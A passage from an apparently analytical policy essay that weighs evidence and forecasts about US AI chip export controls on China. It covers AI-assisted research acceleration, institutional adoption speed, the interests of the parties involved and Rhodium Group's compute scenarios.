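The forecasts differ most over recursive self-improvement. Rhodium Group asks whether full self-improvement, in which models build their successors unaided, would give the leader a decisive advantage or take effect gradually. Anthropic and many supporters of controls expect a decisive advantage and think the United States has limited time to use its lead in compute. Jensen Huang describes self-improvement as another step in normal development.

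The best public evidence comes from an 11-week study inside Anthropic, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models.

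A pseudonymous blogger offers a different explanation in a late-2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). The blogger points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a new acceleration, one might expect the industry's leading edge to have sped up twice. Instead, each company seems to have sped up once, so Anthropic may have benefited from reasoning training later. This explanation fits the public data at least as well as METR's, though METR saw internal evidence that the blogger did not.

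Even people who accept METR's estimate can disagree about what it implies. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats self-improvement as a loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, and the additional research produces better AI. He now expects AI to take over AI research sooner than he previously thought. He is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating, because researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and a shortage could slow the loop.

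This uncertainty affects how useful the chip controls are. If experiments need a lot of compute, withholding chips from China preserves the American advantage in research. If clever automated researchers can manage with few chips, Chinese companies could start the same loop on their existing hardware once their models are good enough. The controls might then delay them by only months, though a few months could matter a great deal if the loop is fast enough.

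### Slow institutions

Some experts expect rapid progress in AI and still doubt that a lead of months would decide much. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that people and organisations will change more slowly than models improve, and that this will determine how quickly AI affects society. For example, AI may find new drugs quickly, but trials still take years. Two of the three made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

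One group of researchers takes recursive self-improvement seriously but sees a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers, which has improved fast, and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. The researchers plan to repeat the test with newer models.

If they are right, a seven-month lag in Chinese models is small compared with the years a ministry or an army may need to reorganise around AI. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they put more effort into making society resilient than into keeping the technology from spreading. Their argument is weakest for organisations with few procedures to change. A hacking unit can adopt a new model in an afternoon, and an AI company can use one in its own research before anyone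 outside the company has seen it.

### One country and no control group

Better data would narrow these disagreements, but the chip controls are very hard to study. China is the only country with a large AI industry that is subject to them, and there is no similar country without controls to compare it with. Researchers therefore struggle to separate the effects of the controls from those of China's shortage of capital and Beijing's own limits on imports.

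The policy being studied also keeps changing. The United States made seven major changes to its rules on AI chips and memory for China between October 2022 and November 2026, or about one every eight months. A company can take longer than that to install a shipment of chips and train a model on them. A study that treats the controls from 2022 to 2026 as a single policy would average the effects of quite different ones.

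Critics and supporters of controls can blame the same result on different causes. Bloomfield and Gordon argue that Washington's swings between strict and lax rules have let Chinese companies stockpile equipment lawfully during the lax periods. Critics can treat those stockpiles as proof that controls fail, while supporters can blame them on Washington never keeping the controls in place long enough.

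In the CSIS debate, Girishankar and Borman report that Chinese developers pay twice the market price for smuggled chips, which they take as evidence that the controls cause delay and disruption. If about a third of China's compute is smuggled, as Epoch AI's median estimate implies, and the rest costs the normal price, the average chip costs a third more and a fixed budget buys a quarter fewer chips. That burden is real but small compared with a sevenfold gap in compute. Macchiavelli, for his part, concedes that there is "little to no empirical evidence" on how far the controls push China to innovate or steal more.

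Much of the most useful evidence is secret. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, on the grounds that the material could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and publish its main conclusions, but readers have to take part of the reasoning on trust. Similarly, an official who has seen intelligence on how China's army uses American chips may have good reasons for supporting chip controls but be unable to share them with an academic critic.

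### Who gains

Chip sellers have the most obvious stake. According to Bloomfield and Gordon, companies headquartered in China accounted for almost half of Qualcomm's sales in 2025, while US government purchases make up less than 1%. The chief executives of Nvidia and Micron travelled to Beijing with President Trump in May 2026, when both companies wanted to sell more in China.

AI developers have interests too. James (2026), in *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message*, asks whether Anthropic's June warning was partly marketing. Strict controls hold back the company's Chinese competitors and may leave more of the scarce chips for American buyers. Funders can influence which questions researchers study. Beijing benefits if foreigners believe the controls are useless, and American officials who approve a sale have a reason to play down its risks.

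A commercial interest can explain why someone makes an argument, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. Huang profits if people believe that controls help Huawei. But Macchiavelli, a university professor who doesn't sell chips, makes much the same claim, which should be judged on evidence about Chinese factories. Dismissing Anthropic's warnings because of its commercial position would also be a mistake.

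Interests are more useful for deciding what to check. Claims need more checking when the people who benefit from them also control the evidence. A statement against the speaker's interest deserves a little extra weight. For example, OpenAI gave its competitors a clearer view of its position when it published its loss data. Huang's calm view of self-improvement is also partly against his interest, since customers who expect an intelligence explosion would probably buy more chips.

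### Rhodium Group's scenarios, worked through

Rhodium Group's scenarios compare strict enforcement with letting Chinese companies rent compute from American cloud providers. They show how two of these causes, forecasts and missing evidence, can change which policy looks better. If Chinese chipmaking grows at the same rate under either policy, strict enforcement leaves the larger American lead in both 2027 and 2030.

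Critics mainly argue that stricter controls make Chinese chipmaking grow faster. Rhodium Group's published results include both slow and fast growth under each policy, but they leave out this possible effect of policy on growth. Comparing slow growth under one policy with slow growth under the other assumes that the controls don't affect how fast Chinese chipmaking grows.

The published numbers are enough for a rough correction. Under strict enforcement, the United States would have five times as much compute as China in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking grows fast, and 17 times as much if it grows slowly. For every 100 American units, China would have 20 in the first case and about six in the second, so faster growth gives it about 14 more. The table assumes that Chinese chipmaking grows slowly if Washington allows rentals, and compares cases in which strict enforcement causes different shares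 of that 14-unit increase.

| Year, and increase caused by strict enforcement | Chinese compute with rentals (US = 100) | Chinese compute with strict enforcement (US = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2027, too soon for a large increase | 14 | 8 |
| 2030, none | 20 | 6 |
| 2030, half the increase | 20 | 13 |
| 2030, the whole increase | 20 | 20 |
| 2030, one and a half times the increase | 20 | 27 |

If AI becomes decisive in 2027, strict enforcement is clearly better at limiting Chinese compute, because new chip factories take years to build. In 2030, it is still better if the controls cause less than the whole increase in Chinese chipmaking, about equal if they cause all of it, and worse if they cause more. This break-even point is approximate because Rhodium Group rounded its figures. If Chinese chipmaking would grow fast under either policy, China would have 33 units of compute with rentals and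 20 with strict enforcement.

There is some evidence that the response would be modest at first. CFR assumed that Huawei would make four million AI chips in 2027, a very aggressive forecast, and calculated that these chips would have only about 2% of the computing power of Nvidia's output that year. IFP, a Washington think tank, likewise thinks that Huawei is constrained more by production than by demand. Both organisations oppose selling China stronger chips, and neither analysis establishes what Chinese factories could produce by 2030.

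The date when powerful AI arrives matters even more after 2030, where the scenarios stop. ICLE contrasts Amodei's short timeline with the view of Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery and doubts that the controls would hold if powerful AI took a decade or more. By 2035, a Chinese industry that grew under strict controls might supply most of what the country needs. ICLE adds that China would then depend less on Taiwanese chips, which might give Beijing less to lose by attacking Taiwan. So people who accept every number in the table can still disagree about strict controls if they expect powerful AI at different dates.

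### What data could settle

New measurements could settle several of these disputes. If gw is right that OpenAI was only catching up, OpenAI's loss curve should flatten during 2027. If AI assistance is driving the gains, the curve should keep falling quickly, and so should other developers' curves. Anthropic published its curve in December 2026, which makes the comparison easier. Repeating Kapoor and colleagues' research test would show whether agents can do open-ended work. Annual counts of the AI processors Chinese factories produce would help show whether output rises faster under strict rules, though Beijing's import limits would still complicate the comparison.

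Some answers will come too late to guide policy. Nobody can wait until 2030 to see how Chinese factories responded before deciding what to license in 2027, so people have to choose which mistake they would rather risk. The United States can't recall chips it has sold, but if it restricts sales, it may not win back customers who switch to Huawei.

Officials' values partly determine whether they would give up a great deal of certain revenue to remove a small chance of catastrophe. Asia Society lists how to weigh security benefits against economic costs as an open question, and measuring chips can't determine how many jobs a given reduction in risk is worth. People also disagree about whether an American lead is good in itself or only useful for preventing particular harms, and about whose losses should count. A US senator and a Malaysian minister could agree on all of Rhodium Group's figures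 and still want different rules, because Malaysia's data centres would lose their Chinese tenants.
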